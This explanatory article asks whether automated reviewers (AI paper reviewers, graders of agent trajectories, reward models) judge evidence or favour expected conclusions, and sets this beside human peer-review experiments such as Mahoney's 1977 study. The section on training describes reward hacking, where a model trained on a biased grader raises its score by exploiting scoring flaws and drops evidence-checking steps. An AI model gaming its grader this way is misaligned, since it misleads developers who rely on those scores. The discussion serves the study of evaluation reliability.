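# Do automated reviewers check the evidence or reward the conclusions they expect?

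## The question and the kinds of reviewer it concerns

In peer review, experts judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. They are supposed to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but they may also respond to the conclusion itself. One way to find out is to show them two reports that differ only in their conclusions. Suppose each report describes a trial that randomly assigns 200 pupils to a reading programme or to ordinary lessons, gives everyone the same test after a year and analyses the scores in the same way. The programme's pupils finish ahead in the first report and behind by the same margin in the second. A reviewer who has promoted the programme for years recommends the first report for publication, but complains that the second has too small a sample and an unsuitable test. Since both reports have the same sample and test, these cannot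 explain why the reviewer judged them differently.

A manipulated-manuscript study sends reviewers versions of one paper that differ only in a chosen detail, such as the direction of the result. The psychologist Michael Mahoney published an early one, on journal referees, in 1977. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a lot of similar judging. They review papers, grade the work of other AI systems and supply the scores that developers use to train those systems. The term "automated reviewer" covers models in all three roles, and the question about the reading programme applies to each.

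### Why accuracy cannot settle it

The usual way to assess a reviewer is to count how often it correctly judges items whose quality is already known. But sound work tends to reach the expected conclusion. For example, most competent trials of an effective drug find that it works. A reviewer who reads only the conclusion will therefore often judge the work correctly.

Some invented figures make the point. Take 1,000 reports, of which 700 are sound and 300 flawed. Suppose that 90% of the sound reports reach the expected conclusion, against 20% of the flawed ones. A reviewer who skips to the end and accepts whatever looks as expected will accept 630 sound reports and 60 flawed ones, and will reject 240 flawed reports and 70 sound ones. That makes 870 correct verdicts, or 87%. In general, if *s* is the share of reports that are sound, *a* the share of sound reports with the expected conclusion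 and *b* the share of flawed reports with it, this reviewer's accuracy is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*).

The formula doesn't include how well the reviewer reads. A second reviewer who works through every methods section but makes random mistakes on 13% of the reports would get the same score. The two differ in which reports they get wrong. The first reviewer misjudges every flawed report with a welcome conclusion and every sound report with an unwelcome one, which are the cases where careful reading matters most.

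Language models raise this worry because they often agree closely with human preferences while relying on superficial cues, according to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026). In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that high agreement is no evidence of valid judgment. A judge can match the correct labels by tracking a surface feature that predicts them.

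### AI paper reviewers

An AI paper reviewer reads a manuscript and writes a review. The largest deployment so far was at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It took the PDF and a text version, and assessed the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run Python code to test a calculation and search the web for related work. It then criticised and revised its draft. The finished review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, and people made the decisions. AAAI is keeping that rule for its 2027 conference, where the assigned reviewers see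 the AI review only after submitting their own.

Other AI paper reviewers do return a verdict. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners, carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished manuscript. Its Automated Reviewer scores papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, among other things, and decides whether to accept or reject them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) used these scores to judge which versions of the AI Scientist did better research.

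Yamada and colleagues validated the Automated Reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of a real conference. Its accuracy on papers from 2017 to 2024 was 65%. Rejecting every paper unread would also have scored 65%, because the conference had rejected most of them. They therefore put more weight on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. On this measure, rejecting everything scores 50%, the Automated Reviewer scores 69%, and human reviewers in an earlier study scored 66%. Balanced accuracy exposes a reviewer that always gives the same answer, but it would not expose one that reads only conclusions. The invented reviewer above does exactly that, yet it judges 90% of the sound reports and 80% of the flawed ones correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 85%.

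Conferences disagree about how much reviewers may use language models. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, prohibited them for core reviewing tasks in 2025, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that at ICML, another large conference, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers working under a ban admitted to using a language model. Poor quality is no longer an obvious objection to AI reviews, since *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found that former journal editors rated them above reviews by well-paid human experts. But the verdict in a highly rated review can still depend on the paper's conclusion rather than its evidence.

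### Graders and the records they read

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, with tools such as a database or a web browser. A grader is a language model whose job is to judge whether the agent did the task well. (Developers often use the word more broadly. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* it also covers automatic tests and human raters.)

An agent's trajectory is the record of its run. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) writes it as τ = (*g*, *s*₀, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*), where *g* is the goal, *s*₀ to *s*ₜ₋₁ are the *t* steps and *a* is the final reply. Each step consists of a thought, a tool call and the observation it returns. Suppose a shop asks an agent whether its new checkout page has raised the share of visitors who buy something. The trajectory might run as follows.

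| Part | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Did the new checkout page raise the share of visitors who buy? | Question |
| Step 1 | Thought: compare the month before the change with the month after. Tool call: query the sales database. Observation: 400 purchases in 10,000 visits before, 480 in 10,000 after. | Intermediate evidence |
| Step 2 | Thought: something else may have changed. Tool call: open this year's marketing calendar. Observation: a discount ran for the last twelve days of the second month. | Intermediate evidence |
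| Step 3 | Thought: leave those days out. Tool call: query the database again without them. Observation: 243 purchases in 6,000 visits. | Intermediate evidence |
| Final reply | The new page made no clear difference. The rise came with the discount. | Conclusion |

Intermediate evidence is whatever lies between the question and the conclusion. In a research paper, it is the methods, data and analysis. In the shop's case, it is the three steps. These matter because the purchase rate seems to climb from 4.0% to 4.8%, and only the second and third steps bring it down to 4.05%.

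Graders differ in how much of this they see. Some see only the request and the final reply, not the calendar. Mohammadi's own example is a customer-service agent that refunds the correct amount without first making the required eligibility check. The customer receives the same message either way, so a grader that reads only the message cannot tell whether the agent made the check.

Other graders read every step. One prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for graders, instructs the model to consider whether the trajectory follows logical steps and achieves the intended goal, explain its reasoning, and finish with TRUE or FALSE. A TRUE may mean that the grader found the steps sound, or that the ending looked right and the grader barely checked the steps. The grader's prompt in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) is stricter. It classes tool results and database changes as trusted evidence and the agent's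 own claims as untrusted, and it instructs the grader to check the claims against the evidence. Only a test can show whether a grader follows its prompt.

A written record can also be incomplete. An agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. A tool-using grader can check this because it receives the trajectory along with the means to run code, query databases or open files. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a grader that must decide from a fixed text. The tool-using grader works in a loop, using the result of each check in later checks or in the verdict. In the shop's case, it could open the marketing calendar and rerun the last query.

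Developers use graders' verdicts to compare models, to select training data and, increasingly, as rewards in training. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, attribute the demand for graders to agents now producing more and longer trajectories than people can grade by hand. The paper adds that earlier work assessed tool-using graders only on aggregate accuracy. The difficulty with the 1,000 reports therefore applies to these graders too. A grader that could have opened the calendar may still have based its verdict on the reply alone.

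### Reward models

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write it as a function *r* = *R*(*p*, τ), where *p* is a problem and τ here stands for the chain of reasoning that leads to the answer. Developers use the score to pick the best of several answers, to filter model-written reasoning before training on it, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

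It is easier to see how a reward model comes to favour conclusions than how a grader does, because the reward model's training labels can be inspected. Many reward models for mathematics learn from worked solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. These labels do not separate a valid derivation from a flawed one that happens to reach the right answer, so a model can fit them well by learning what right answers look like.

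A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the earlier steps, so it can show where the reasoning went wrong. This sometimes keeps a reviewer from rewarding the conclusion instead of the reasoning, but Liu and colleagues distinguish two meanings that a step's label can have. Some developers label a step by whether it is correct in itself, and others by how likely it is to lead to the right final answer. With the second kind of label, the score still depends on the conclusion, so an invalid step can score high if solutions that include it tend to reach the right answer.

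### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what influences a reviewer's verdicts, an experimenter takes the unaltered version of a paper or trajectory, called the clean parent, and makes a copy with one change. The reviewer judges both versions. If its verdicts differ by more than they would between two readings of the same text, the change caused the difference. The comparison works even when nobody knows the ideal score.

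The evidence effect is how much a reviewer's verdict changes when the experimenter falsifies the evidence and keeps the conclusion. In an altered version of the shop's trajectory, the agent might open last year's calendar by mistake, find a discount on the same twelve days and carry on as before. The final reply is word for word the same, but it no longer has any support. A reviewer that checks the evidence should mark this version down, but a grader that sees only the request and the reply cannot, because its input has not changed.

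The conclusion effect is how much the verdict changes when the conclusion becomes less expected and the quality of the evidence stays the same. To measure it, the experimenter has to change the data as well as the final reply, because a reviewer would be right to object to a reply that contradicts the steps. If the last query returned 288 purchases instead of 243, the rate without the discount days would be 4.8%, and the agent could properly reply that sales rose after the new page appeared and that the discount does not explain the rise. The agent carries out the same three steps equally well in both versions. If a grader expects redesigns to increase sales and passes only the version in which this one does, the difference between its verdicts is the conclusion effect. The expectation might come from patterns in the model's training text or from a remark in its instructions.

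Neither the evidence effect nor the conclusion effect means much alone. Chen and colleagues require a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question unchanged, and to change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. A grader that passes everything meets only the first requirement, since its conclusion effect and evidence effect are both zero. A grader that marks down any text the experimenter has edited would seem to have a good evidence effect. To detect this failure, the experimenter needs neutral edits, which change the wording or layout without affecting the soundness of the work. The fuller test for graders is based on four versions of one report: the original, one with the evidence changed, one with the conclusion changed, and one with both changed. How small the conclusion effect should be is debatable, since a very surprising result may deserve closer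 scrutiny.

### When the verdict trains a model

A reviewer's bias matters more when its verdicts are used to train a model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes one common arrangement, in which a grader scores an answer on several written criteria and a weighted sum turns the scores into a reward, *r* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ. Training then adjusts the model to increase its reward. If the grader favoured the expected conclusion, the shop's agent would get a higher reward for reporting that the new page had raised sales, and opening the calendar could only lower that reward. Over many rounds, training would tend to remove that step. Even a grader that correctly recognises right answers can do some of this damage, because supervision by outcome alone can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *GroundEval* (2026)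 cites this result from earlier work on step-by-step supervision.

Training a model on a biased reviewer's scores can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing better work. A biased human referee misjudges one paper at a time, and other referees may disagree, but a biased reward pushes every training update in the same direction. The trained model would produce work that its grader rates highly, so no one could detect the problem from the grader's scores.

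## Mahoney's 1977 experiment: one manuscript with different results

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether rewards can backfire. Behaviourists, who explain behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it, favoured rewarding children for their schoolwork. Critics replied that a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles may come to value the puzzles less, and lose interest when the prizes stop. Most behaviourists denied this and argued that rewards often increase interest. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) wrote up an invented experiment on the question and sent versions with different results to behaviourist reviewers. He wanted to test whether they would show confirmatory bias, the tendency to judge work more kindly when it supports one's beliefs.

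*Publish or politic* (Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz, 1975) had already reported a similar experiment with a political subject, although Mahoney thought his was the first controlled experiment on journal reviewing. Reviewers were sent a brief report on the psychological well-being of student activists and non-activists. It had two versions, identical except that the two groups were swapped in the results and discussion. The reviewers' politics sometimes affected whether they thought the report publishable, but had little effect on their ratings for specific criteria of scientific quality. These reviewers knew they were in a study, which they were told was about a new evaluation form, whereas Mahoney's believed they were helping to decide on a real publication.

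### The manuscript and its five versions

Mahoney selected 75 people from the 1974 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which energetically promoted behaviourist methods. He randomly assigned them to five groups of 15 and invited them to review a short article for a volume on current issues in behaviour modification. They did not learn the author's name or institution. An associate editor of the journal had approved the introduction and methods, so those sections gave the reviewers no obvious reason to reject the article.

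The invented experiment followed three groups of preschool children, who could do wooden puzzles or look at books. After two weeks of observation, one group spent four weeks winning toy prizes for solving more puzzles. During those weeks, an exposure group had the same puzzles and books but no prizes, and a control group had neither puzzles nor books. After a six-week break, all the children had daily access to the puzzles and books for another four weeks, without prizes. This last period mattered most because the dispute was about what happens when rewards end.

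The results appeared in tables and in a graph with three curves, A, B and C. In the version with positive results, which favoured behaviourism, curve A showed the rewarded children and curve C the exposure group. For the version with negative results, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of A and C and left the control group's curve B unchanged. The rewarded children now trailed the exposure group by as much as they had led it before. The quality of the evidence was the same in both versions, so the difference between the marks reviewers gave the two versions is a conclusion effect.

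*Prior and Prejudice* (2020), a paper on conference reviewing, describes a related bias, positive-outcome bias, as a preference for studies that reject the null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect. Mahoney's swap did not test for this bias, because both versions reported an effect.

The other three groups received different material:

- **No results.** These reviewers saw only the introduction and methods. Mahoney told them that the rest was in preparation and that the editor would assess it separately.
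- **Mixed results with a favourable discussion.** Curve A was higher than curve C in the final period but was falling, so the conclusion depended on whether the reader looked at height or slope. The discussion argued that rewards had not undermined the children's interest.
- **Mixed results with an unfavourable discussion.** The curves were equally ambiguous, but the discussion argued that rewards had undermined it.

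Mahoney could not predict how reviewers would read the ambiguous curves, so he swapped the labels in about half the copies of each mixed version. The positive and negative versions had no discussion section, and reviewers were again told that it was coming.

Mahoney received 67 reviews, or 89% of those he had asked for. Many were long and careful, and one reviewer worked out an analysis of variance by hand on the invented data. Mahoney then explained the deception and sent out a questionnaire. Of the 57 people who answered, only four had been somewhat suspicious. Thirteen reacted negatively, mostly to the deception. Armstrong (1982) writes in *Is Review By Peers As Fair As It Appears?* that Mahoney later reported that the experiment had led to attempts to have him fired.

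### How the ratings differed

The reviewers rated each part of the manuscript as poor, marginal, adequate or good, and recommended rejection, major revisions, minor revisions or acceptance. Mahoney scored the four options on each scale as 0, 2, 4 and 6. The averages were as follows.

| Rating | Positive results | Negative results | No results | Mixed results, favourable discussion | Mixed results, unfavourable discussion |
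|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic relevance | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Data presentation | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Discussion | – | – | – | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

On average, reviewers rated the methodology slightly better than adequate when the results were positive, but only slightly better than marginal when the same methods section came with negative results. The average recommendation fell from between minor and major revisions to just below major revisions. Relevance ratings hardly changed, so Armstrong was wrong that reviewers marked those down as well.

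The written comments differed in the same way. One reviewer of the positive version had not seen the discussion section but doubted that it could be "very far off the mark". A reviewer of the negative version, who also had not seen a discussion section, could not imagine what it could contain to save the paper.

The statistical support for the difference in methodology ratings is weak. Mahoney compared the two groups with a *t* test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, a measure of how far chance would typically move it. The result was 2.06, just above the 2.00 needed for significance at the 5% level. An *F* test of whether the five groups differed at all on methodology gave 1.35, which chance alone would exceed about a quarter of the time. This does not refute the *t* test, because Mahoney had planned to compare positive with negative results, and the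 *F* test dilutes that comparison with three other groups. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The paper's confidence intervals should give the range of differences compatible with the data, but they are centred on the *t* values instead of the differences between averages. Centred correctly, the interval for methodology runs from about 0.1 to 3.5 points, so the true effect could be negligible or more than half the scale.

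The other ratings give somewhat firmer results. The *t* values for positive against negative results were 2.58 for data presentation, 2.35 for scientific contribution and 2.21 for the recommendation. The *F* tests on all three were significant at the 1% level, partly because of the very low marks for mixed results. But all three ratings come from the same 26 people, whose marks tended to rise and fall together, so they are not independent confirmations. The correlation between their methodology ratings and their recommendations was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

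Mahoney suspected a halo effect, in which a general impression affects the mark for every part. The correlation doesn't show whether reviewers rejected the paper because the methods seemed weak or marked the methods down after deciding to reject it. Either way, asking for a separate mark on methodology did not stop the results from affecting that mark. Graders that score an agent's answer on several written criteria could have the same problem.

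Reviewers who saw no results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, close to the 3.2 for positive results and well above the 1.8 for negative ones, so most of the effect seems to have been a penalty for negative results rather than a reward for positive ones. The methodology ratings are less clear, since the no-results group's 3.4 lies between the other two. Mahoney wrote that reviewers without results were more generous than those who read results, but the tests in his table compare them only with the negative-results group. They may also have been generous because they gave the unseen parts the benefit of the doubt. Several qualified their praise by assuming that the rest would be reasonable, and others complained that reviewing half a paper felt strange.

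Mahoney nevertheless suggested that journals might ask reviewers to judge relevance and methods before seeing the results. Armstrong proposed a practical version for controversial papers. The reviewer would first assess a note describing the hypotheses, design and methods, and only then open a sealed package with the complete paper.

The discussion sections made no detectable difference. Reviewers gave mixed results low marks whether the author interpreted them as support for behaviourism or as evidence against it, and the recommendation was slightly higher with the unfavourable discussion, 1.4 against 0.5. This is only weak evidence that reviewers respond to the data and ignore the author's interpretation, because the marks were near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. In both versions the author also drew a firm conclusion from ambiguous data, which a careful reviewer could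 reasonably criticise.

### The misprint

The experiment's best-known result came from an accidental error in the manuscript. The methods section said that the experimenter had randomly divided eight children into groups of three, although eight is not divisible by three. Mahoney had meant to write 12, and the tables showed data for 12 children. Reviewers who saw results could therefore notice two contradictions, while those who saw no results could notice only one. Mahoney counted how many reviewers in each group pointed out the problem. He reported percentages, but the group sizes can be worked out because only one set fits both the percentages and the total of 67 reviews.

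| Version | Reviewers who noted the problem | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Negative results | 10 of 14 | 71.4% |
| No results | 5 of 14 | 35.7% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 7 of 13 | 53.8% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 4 of 14 | 28.6% |

Mahoney compared the positive and negative groups with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Together the two groups had 26 reviewers, of whom 13 noted the problem. If the direction of the results made no difference, those 13 would be spread over the two groups by chance. The probability that exactly *k* of them had received positive results would then be

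C(13, *k*) × C(13, 12 − *k*) / C(26, 12),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The denominator is 9,657,700. The numerator is 204,490 for *k* = 3, 22,308 for *k* = 2, 1,014 for *k* = 1 and 13 for *k* = 0. These add up to 227,825, so the probability of three or fewer is 0.0236. An equally lopsided split in the other direction is just as likely, which gives a two-sided *p* value of 0.047.

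That is barely below the 5% threshold, and one different review could have put it above. *p* would have been 0.11 if four reviewers of positive results had mentioned the misprint instead of three, or 0.06 if nine reviewers of negative results had mentioned it instead of ten. Mahoney also had not planned this comparison, since he did not know about the misprint when he designed the study. A chi-squared test for any difference in rates among all five groups gives a *p* value of about 0.08.

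In the mixed-results groups, 28.6% of reviewers noted the misprint when the discussion was unfavourable, against 53.8% when it was favourable. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people look harder for mistakes when they dislike a paper's conclusions. A general dislike of the paper does not explain the pattern any better. Reviewers gave the unfavourable mixed version a lower average recommendation than the negative version, yet they noted the misprint about as rarely as reviewers of positive results did. The gap between the two mixed groups may be due to chance (exact test, *p* = 0.25). But if chance can produce a gap of 25 percentage points in groups this small, it could also have contributed a good deal to the 46-point gap between positive and negative results.

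Even if the main difference is real, it has two possible explanations. Reviewers may have read negative results more closely and so noticed the misprint more often. Or they may have noticed it equally often in both versions, but those who liked the results didn't mention it because they took it for a typing error. Mahoney counted only what reviewers wrote down, so his count can't distinguish between these explanations.

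The misprint also can't be used to measure the evidence effect, because every copy contained it and there was no correct version for comparison. In a later, larger trial with 210 reviewers, researchers planted errors on purpose. The European Association of Science Editors summarises that trial in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010).

### How far the reviewers agreed

Mahoney also asked the reviewers to predict how closely their marks would match those of other reviewers. Agreement is given here as an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the things judged rather than between the judges. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On average, the reviewers predicted values between 0.69 and 0.74, depending on the item. The actual values were −0.07 for relevance, 0.03 for methodology,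 −0.01 for the discussion, and 0.30 for each of data presentation, scientific contribution and the recommendation.

Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, called the experiment one of the best controlled studies of peer review and thought the low agreement was probably genuine. He pointed out that in ordinary journal records, reviewers may disagree because they handle different papers or know who the authors are, whereas Mahoney had removed such differences.

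But removing them creates a problem for the coefficient. Mahoney's figures can be recovered from his *F* statistics with the formula

(*F* − 1) / (*F* + *n* − 1),

where *n* is the average number of marks per version. For methodology, *F* = 1.35 and *n* = 12.6, which gives 0.03. For the recommendation, *F* = 6.69 and *n* = 13.2, which gives 0.30. So the "things judged" were the five versions of the manuscript. All five had the same methods section, and a panel that judged it with no bias at all would still have scored about zero. The higher figure for the recommendation reflects the fact that the versions received different verdicts, which is partly the very difference that Mahoney attributed to bias. If the reviewers had been more biased in the same direction, they would have appeared to agree more. Cicchetti recognised the general danger, noting that reviewers who all apply the same biased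 criterion become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) found a similar effect in real grant applications. Estimates of agreement between reviewers were likely to be zero when they covered only applications from a narrow range of quality. The reviewers' predictions of around 0.7 may well have been too high, but Mahoney's coefficients are a poor measure of how far off they were.

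The spread of marks within each group is better evidence of disagreement. Among the reviewers of negative results, who all read the same text, the methodology ratings had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on a scale of only six. In the group that received mixed results and the unfavourable discussion, one reviewer found no fault with the method or the data analysis, while another called the article "bizarre" and rejected it. Such disagreement can arise without bias. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, argues that specialists with different training notice different features of the same work, so even a healthy review system will produce conflicting judgments. Mahoney warned against treating agreement as the goal, since reviewers who share a prejudice could agree perfectly.

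### Whether belief was the cause

Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs about rewards from their connection with the journal instead of asking them, which is reasonable for the group but uncertain for any one person. One reviewer who saw no results wrote that the study would merit publication only if the rewarded children's performance deteriorated, which is the opposite of what Mahoney's theory would predict. If the sample included several such reviewers, they would have weakened the measured effect, and the bias among committed behaviourists could be larger than the average bias across the sample.

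A bigger problem is that Mahoney had no reviewers from the other side of the dispute. Behaviourists preferred the positive version, but perhaps critics of behaviourism would have preferred it too. For example, any reader might find it more useful to learn that a popular teaching method works than that it fails. To show that the reviewers' own beliefs caused the difference, Mahoney would have had to send both versions to critics too and see whether they preferred the negative one. Abramowitz and colleagues made this kind of comparison by recruiting both more and less liberal reviewers. Even a clear reversal would not show that the bias was unreasonable, because surprising results may deserve extra scrutiny.

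The experiment also used only one manuscript, about a heated dispute in one field. Reviewers may care less about the direction of the results when they have no stake in the question.

### The experiment on self-citation

Mahoney ran a companion experiment with Kazdin and Kenigsberg, which he cited in 1977 as an unpublished manuscript. It appeared in 1978 in *Getting published*. According to Cicchetti, they sent one manuscript to 68 volunteer reviewers for two behaviourist journals. In half the copies, the invented author supported the argument by citing his own forthcoming publications. Independently of this, half the copies listed the author at a prestigious institution and the other half at a relatively unknown college.

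Reviewers rated the manuscript as more innovative and more publishable when the author cited himself, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. The self-citations made the author look accomplished but didn't change the study's methods or findings, so the reviewers were responding to something other than its evidence or conclusion. The author's institution made no significant difference to their ratings or recommendations. That may be because none of the four institutions Mahoney and his colleagues used was known for behaviourist psychology, and a famous name from outside the field may not have impressed behaviourists much.

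## The 2010 orthopaedics trial and later tests of human reviewers

In 2008 and 2009, the orthopaedic surgeon Seth Leopold and his colleagues ran an experiment similar to Mahoney's, published as *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (Emerson, Warme and colleagues, 2010). Mahoney had about 13 reviewers for each version of his manuscript, and Leopold's team had about eight times as many. They inserted errors deliberately, whereas the misprint that made Mahoney's experiment famous was an accident. They also compared a trial that found an effect with one that found none, while both of Mahoney's versions had reported an effect.

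### One antibiotic trial with two outcomes

The invented trial tested antibiotics for preventing infections after joint replacements and spine surgery. Every patient supposedly received a dose before the operation, and a randomly chosen half continued antibiotics for another 24 hours. One regimen did better in the positive version of the manuscript, while neither clearly did better in the no-difference version. The rest of the text was identical, including five errors that the team had planted in the same places. Science News' *Journal bias*, a report from the congress where Leopold presented the results in 2009, describes them as subtle mistakes that only a trained and careful reader would find. BioMed Central's *Publication bias* noted that the manuscript followed CONSORT, a standard set of rules for reporting randomised trials.

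Leopold deliberately chose two regimens that surgeons were still debating, so either answer could change what they did. If the extra day of antibiotics makes no difference, for example, they can stop prescribing it. If nobody had expected the treatment to work, a reviewer might reasonably have found a null result dull.

The participants reviewed for either *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* or *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. The team warned them that they might receive a test manuscript during the year and let them opt out, but did not identify it when it arrived. The team randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one of the two versions, and 210 sent in a review.

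| | Positive version | No-difference version | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% | < 0.001 |
| Planted errors reported, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 | < 0.001 |
| Score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 | 0.005 |

If the two groups were roughly equal in size, as random assignment would normally make them, the percentages in the first row fit only one division of the 210 reviews. Of the 110 reviewers who received the positive version, 107 recommended it and 3 turned it down, while 80 of the other 100 recommended the no-difference version and 20 turned it down. An odds ratio divides the odds of a favourable verdict in one group by the odds in the other, and a value of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio for these counts is (107/3) / (80/20), or about 8.9, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6 to 31. The whole interval is above 1, so there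 is little doubt that these reviewers preferred the positive version, although the size of the bias is very uncertain.

According to Science News, the results differed considerably between the two journals. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, 97% and 90% did, a gap that was not statistically significant. With roughly 50 reviewers per version at each journal, a 7-point gap could easily be chance, but the true gap could also be 15 points. Reviewers at the first journal accounted for most of the overall effect.

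Leopold was more troubled by the methods scores than by the recommendations. A reviewer might think the no-difference paper too uninteresting to publish, but that is no reason to score the same methods section lower. A reviewer could reasonably look harder at the sample size in the no-difference version, because a trial that finds no difference may have had too few patients to detect one. That partly defends the lower scores, but it doesn't explain why reviewers caught different numbers of planted errors in the two versions, since the errors were equally wrong in both.

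The reviewers of the no-difference version reported about twice as many of these errors. As with Mahoney's misprint, they may have read more closely or only reported more of what they noticed. Reviewers who intend to reject a paper may also write longer lists of complaints, which include more of the planted errors by chance. Counting complaints about the sound passages too would help distinguish closer reading from a general readiness to complain.

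A paper's language may affect reviewers in the same way as its conclusion. Science News also describes an older Scandinavian experiment in which Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, and his colleagues gave reviewers the same paper in either English or their own language. Reviewers rated the English version as stronger and missed its planted errors more often. A paper's language has nothing to do with its findings, so reviewers may overlook errors in any paper that impresses them, and a positive result may be only one way to do that.

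### Later experiments

Emerson and colleagues used a single manuscript, and one trial can't show whether other reviewers would treat other papers the same way. Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, looked for the same bias at a psychology conference they organised in 2015. They added an invented abstract to the real submissions, in four versions that varied whether the result was significant and whether the study was presented as original or a replication. Each of the 127 reviewers saw one version. The organisers had preregistered their plan for the experiment.

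The version with the significant result scored about 1 point higher on a 10-point scale (*p* = 0.039). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the *p* value, runs from almost 0 to almost 2 points, so the effect could be trivial or fairly large. Whether the study was original made no difference. Elson and colleagues concluded that there was some evidence of a small bias, but that it probably had little influence on which submissions their conference accepted.

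Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous science blogger who gave the conference's keynote speech, points out in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that the setting could have increased or reduced the bias. The abstracts had at most 300 words, so reviewers had little to judge except the result, which might have made the bias larger than it would be for a full paper. But these psychologists were also unusually aware of the bias against null results and may have tried to resist it. The few earlier experiments of this kind generally found larger effects.

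Individual reviewers can also differ widely from the average. In *The role of results in deciding to publish*, Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2023) asked researchers to imagine two studies, one with a *p* value of 0.02 and one with a *p* value of 0.26. Sixty of them answered as reviewers, and on average they were 14 percentage points more likely to recommend the significant study. But 36 of the 60 gave the two studies chances within 5 points of each other. If those 36 differences average out to about zero, the other 24 people must have preferred the significant study by about 36 points on average. So an author with a null result might see no bias from one reviewer and severe bias from the next. However, only about one in ten invited researchers took part, and since everybody saw both studies, they could easily guess what the survey was about. Some may have given the answer they thought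 a good reviewer should give.

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, disguised their purpose better. They showed 480 economists short descriptions of four studies each, and randomly varied several details at once, including the seniority and university of the researchers. One description was of a trial in Texas that gave 594 students from low-income backgrounds $8,000 each and compared them with 594 who received nothing extra. In one version, the money raised the share of students who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points. In the other, it raised the share by 1.1 points. The standard error was 2.9 points in both, so the 95% confidence intervals were equally wide:

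- from 0.9 to 12.3 points in the version with a significant result
- from −4.6 to 6.8 points in the version with a null result.

The economists thought a study with a null result was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published in a given journal. This is partly a prediction about other people, so it could be a realistic view of how journals behave. But the economists also gave their own opinions of the studies' quality, and they rated the null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower. The penalty was about the same among journal editors as among PhD students. It was also similar for all five studies that Chopra and colleagues used, which is some evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one manuscript.

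The experiment also tests whether reviewers penalise a null result because it is null or because they did not expect it, which Emerson and colleagues could not separate. Chopra and colleagues added an invented expert forecast to some of the descriptions. In the Texas example, 24 experts had predicted an effect of either 5.7 points or 0.2 points. When the predicted effect was close to zero, the penalty for a null result was about the same as with no forecast. When the predicted effect was large, the estimated chance of publication for a null result was a further 6.3 points lower. So the economists seem to have penalised null results even when the experts had predicted them, and perhaps more when they had not. The evidence for this larger penalty is weaker, since the difference between the two kinds of forecast was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.073) and the forecasts had no detectable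 effect on the quality ratings.

In a smaller experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked 95 graduate students and early-career researchers how precisely each study had estimated its main result. The participants rated the null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise, although the precision was the same in both versions. At least part of the penalty was therefore a mistake and can't be defended by saying that null results come from weak studies. The main drawback of these experiments is that participants read a few paragraphs in an online survey instead of reviewing a paper, and only 3.4% of the economists invited to the main experiment completed it.

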